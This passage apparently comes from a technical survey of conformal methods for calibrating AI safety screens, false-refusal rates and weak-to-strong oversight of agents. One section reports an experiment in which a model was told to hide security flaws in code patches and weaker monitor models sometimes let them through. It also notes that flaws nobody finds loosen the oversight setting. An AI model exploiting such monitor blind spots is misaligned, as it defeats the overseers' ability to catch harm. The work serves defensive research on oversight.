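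One remedy is to generate and check an answer in every round, even if the system won't release it. Khosravi and Huo (2026) do this in *Conformal Selective Acting* for a language model whose answers an automatic verifier can check. If their system checked only released answers, its guarantee would still hold, but it could never certify a more permissive threshold than the current one.

When checking every round takes too much work, the operator can audit a random share π of all rounds, whatever the system decided, and divide each observed loss by π. This gives an unbiased estimate of the average loss. Khosravi and Huo prove that auditing this way multiplies their bound on the time needed to certify a threshold by up to 1/π. If the operator audits 10% of rounds, certification may therefore take ten times as many rounds but about the same number of labels.

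Audits work better for false refusals than for missed harms. Anthropic's production system refused 0.050% of queries, so a random audit of 10,000 queries would include only about five refusals. The operator can instead audit refusals more often and weight each case by the inverse of its probability of selection. For example, auditing half of the refusals and one in 1,000 of the other queries would yield about 250 refusals and 1,000 other queries per million. But if one in 10,000 of the queries that pass is harmful, the 1,000 audits of those queries have only about a 10% chance of finding one. If they find one, it counts as 1,000 missed harms, so the estimate is very noisy. Agents' blocked actions are harder to audit than withheld answers, because a reviewer can read an answer, but the effects of a payment or a deleted file may appear only if the action takes place or the operator simulates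 it.

### Changing the setting after every error

When labels do arrive, the operator can adjust the setting after each one. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the standard rule. Applied to false refusals, the screen refuses a request when its conformal p-value is at most a working level αₜ. After each harmless request, the operator sets

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

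where eₜ is 1 for a false refusal and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A false refusal lowers the level sharply, and each correct decision raises it a little.

The long-run guarantee requires no assumption about the data. If the level falls below 0, the screen refuses nothing, so no false refusals occur and the level rises again. If it exceeds 1, the screen refuses everything and the level falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up T updates gives

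average error − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁ at t = T) / (γT).

The average can be at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT) above or below the budget. With γ = 0.01 and 10,000 requests, this limit is about 0.01, so for a 1% budget the average is guaranteed to be between 0% and 2%. The upper limit is tighter if the operator starts cautiously. With α₁ = 1%, the average can exceed the budget by at most 0.02 percentage points.

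The guarantee depends only on the update and the record of errors, so it holds even with a poor scorer. For example, *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the prediction sets are built and keeps the same guarantee.

A good long-run average can hide a period with many errors. Suppose a screen receives 1,000 harmless requests a week, with α = 1%, γ = 0.01 and α₁ = 1%. For five weeks, every harmless request is unusually easy and scores among the lowest 40% of calibration scores. The screen makes no false refusals, and the working level rises to 51%. In the sixth week, traffic returns to normal. The screen refuses about half of harmless requests at first, and about a third of the first 100. By the end of the week, the level is back near 1% and the screen has made about 60 false refusals. The false refusal rate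 for that week is about 6%, but the six-week average is about 1%, which is the target.

A smaller step size would have kept the level from rising so far, but the screen would then react more slowly to real changes. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that steps that shrink at a suitable rate keep the long-run guarantee for fixed, bounded scores, and that the threshold settles if the data are stable. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), presents a method that adapts to the size of the shift and bounds the error over shorter periods. Those bounds need additional assumptions about how smoothly the error changes with the working level.

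### Tuning an agent's caution

*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack et al., 2023) applies the same kind of update directly to decisions. If a larger λ makes a system more cautious, the operator sets

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

where ℓₜ is the latest loss and η is now the step size. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use this rule to supervise a strong AI agent with weaker models, in a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight. The agent proposes several actions, including a safe baseline. Each overseer scores every action, and an action's penalty is the total amount by which its scores differ from the baseline's. The system picks the action with the highest value of

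usefulness to the agent − λ × penalty.

At some level λ̄, the penalty outweighs any gain and the system always chooses the baseline. If the baseline never causes a loss, the average loss over T rounds is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T,

even if an adversary chooses the situations. With a step size of 0.01, 10,000 rounds and a starting point 1 below λ̄, the excess is at most 1.01 percentage points. Late feedback adds to it. If losses arrive up to 500 rounds late, the bound rises by another five points.

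Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. The lowest-effort patch was the baseline. In half of the cases on average, the researchers told the model to hide a security flaw in the highest-effort patch. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, scored each patch using ten calls and saw only four random files from the project in each call. The last column of the table shows the expected result of choosing at random between the highest-effort and baseline patches, with the same share of flawed patches.

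| Setting | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always baseline | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| α = 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| α = 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always highest effort | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The share of flawed patches stayed close to the target. But the method solved only one to four more problems than random choice would have, so the overseers' scores contributed little. In a test on text adventure games with targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the rates of avoidable ethical violations were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. At the 15% target, the agent earned as much reward as it did without oversight.

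The update requires a record of every loss, which was possible here because the researchers had themselves requested the flaws. In deployment, a flaw that nobody finds counts as a success and makes the setting less cautious, so the true loss rate can settle above the target. Overman and Bayati also acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

### Certifying the most permissive threshold

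Khosravi and Huo want a limit that applies throughout deployment. Their example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of a model's released answers to fail an automatic check. An early cluster of failures would break that contract even if the average later fell below 5%.

Their system releases an answer if its uncertainty score is at most λ. It tests several candidate values of λ at once and keeps a separate betting capital for each. For every answer that a candidate would release, it multiplies that candidate's capital by 1 + bα if the answer is correct and by 1 − b(1 − α) if it is wrong. If the candidate's error rate is α or higher, the capital doesn't grow on average. The system certifies a candidate once its capital reaches 2m/δ, where m is the number of candidates. It then uses the largest certified λ, and releases nothing if it has certified none.

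The guarantee limits the error rate among released answers to α plus a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number released. With high probability, this limit holds at all times simultaneously for errors the verifier can detect. The guarantee requires that lower thresholds be safer and that a certified threshold stay safe. If the model may get worse, the operator can restart the procedure on a schedule, which cancels all certificates. Khosravi and Huo estimate that recertifying takes about 100 to 400 rounds.

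Certifying a threshold takes much longer with a small budget. With 15 candidates, δ = 5% and the paper's formula for the stake b, it takes about 106 answers at a 20% budget if all are correct, about 2,300 at 5%, and about 63,000 at 1%. Much of this delay comes from the small stakes. The paper's proof that the bet is valid allows larger ones, and at a 5% budget, a stake at the paper's cap would require only about 250 correct answers. But larger stakes lose more capital after an error. In the experiments, calibration data gave the system a head start.

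The researchers ran the system ten times on each of eight sets of medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical questions, with budgets from 5% to 25%. It released 29% to 72% of answers and never exceeded its budget, while adaptive conformal inference exceeded the budget in every run. The results were worse when the researchers arranged questions in 16 deliberately difficult orders and ran each order ten times.

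| Method | Runs that exceeded the budget | Orders in which it released nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 160 | 9 of 16 |
| Conformal risk control | 36 of 160 | 9 of 16 |
| Learn Then Test | 40 of 160 | 10 of 16 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 135 of 160 | 0 of 16 |

The table shows that Khosravi and Huo's method avoided errors in more than half of the difficult orders by releasing nothing. This contradicts the claim in their abstract that the method stayed within budget and kept releasing answers in every setting.

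### Choosing among responses

An operator can respond to rising errors in ways other than changing λ. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses a response and accounts for its cost. The system uses unlabelled data to estimate whether the inputs, the correct answers or one subgroup has changed. It also audits random cases from a recent window and adds a margin to their average loss to get an upper bound on the current error rate.

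If the bound is below a limit, the controller may do nothing, recalibrate the model's confidence (0.2 cost units), adapt the model to recent inputs (1 unit) or request labels (0.05 units each). If the bound is above the limit, the controller hands cases to people (0.3 units) and schedules either a return to an earlier model (1.5 units) or retraining (12 units). A minimum waiting time prevents it from rolling back or retraining too often.

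The table gives results for a classifier that looks for cancer in tissue images from a changing series of hospitals, with a 20% limit on errors.

| Method | Total cost | Steps above the limit | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Controller without the error bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Controller with the error bound | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

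The full controller detected changes only two steps earlier than the alarms did, so nearly all of its advantage came from how it responded. Lamaakal and colleagues don't report how many cases the controller handed to people, which makes the comparison incomplete.

It is also unclear whether the total cost of 24.6 units includes the audit labels. At 0.05 units each, that total would cover at most 492 labels. But by the paper's formula, certifying a 20% limit at step 1,000 with δ = 5% takes about 370 audited cases from the current window, even if none is an error. Certifying a 1% limit would take about 210,000, because the formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare errors.

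### When to recalibrate from scratch

A calibration guarantee covers only the complete system that the operator calibrated. A new model version, system prompt, scorer or steering vector can change the error rate at the same λ, so the operator has to calibrate again. Khosravi and Huo point out that a test calibrated on an earlier version of a score doesn't carry over to an updated one. Automatic responses that adapt or retrain the model also require recalibration because they change the system.

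| Change | What the operator needs before choosing a new λ |
|---|---|
| Model, system prompt, steering vector or steered layer | New replies to the calibration prompts, with new labels |
| Scorer only | New scores for the labelled cases, if the developer didn't train the new scorer on them |
| Definition of harm | New labels |
| Users, topics or languages | A new random sample of live traffic |

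If a monitor raises an alarm, the operator should recalibrate on cases that arrive afterwards. The cases just before the alarm helped trigger it because they contained many errors, so they aren't a fair sample of what will follow. Until recalibration is complete, the operator can use a more cautious fallback, such as human review.

The operator also needs to restart the monitor after each change, or errors from the old system will affect the assessment of the new one. Each restart creates another chance of a false alarm. An operator who wants a total chance of 5% over all future versions can give the j-th version a fraction 6/(π²j²) of that 5%. With weekly updates, the 52nd version would get a false-alarm probability of only about 0.001%, so its monitor would require much more evidence to raise an alarm. An operator who updates every week may therefore prefer to accept a fixed false-alarm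 rate for each version.
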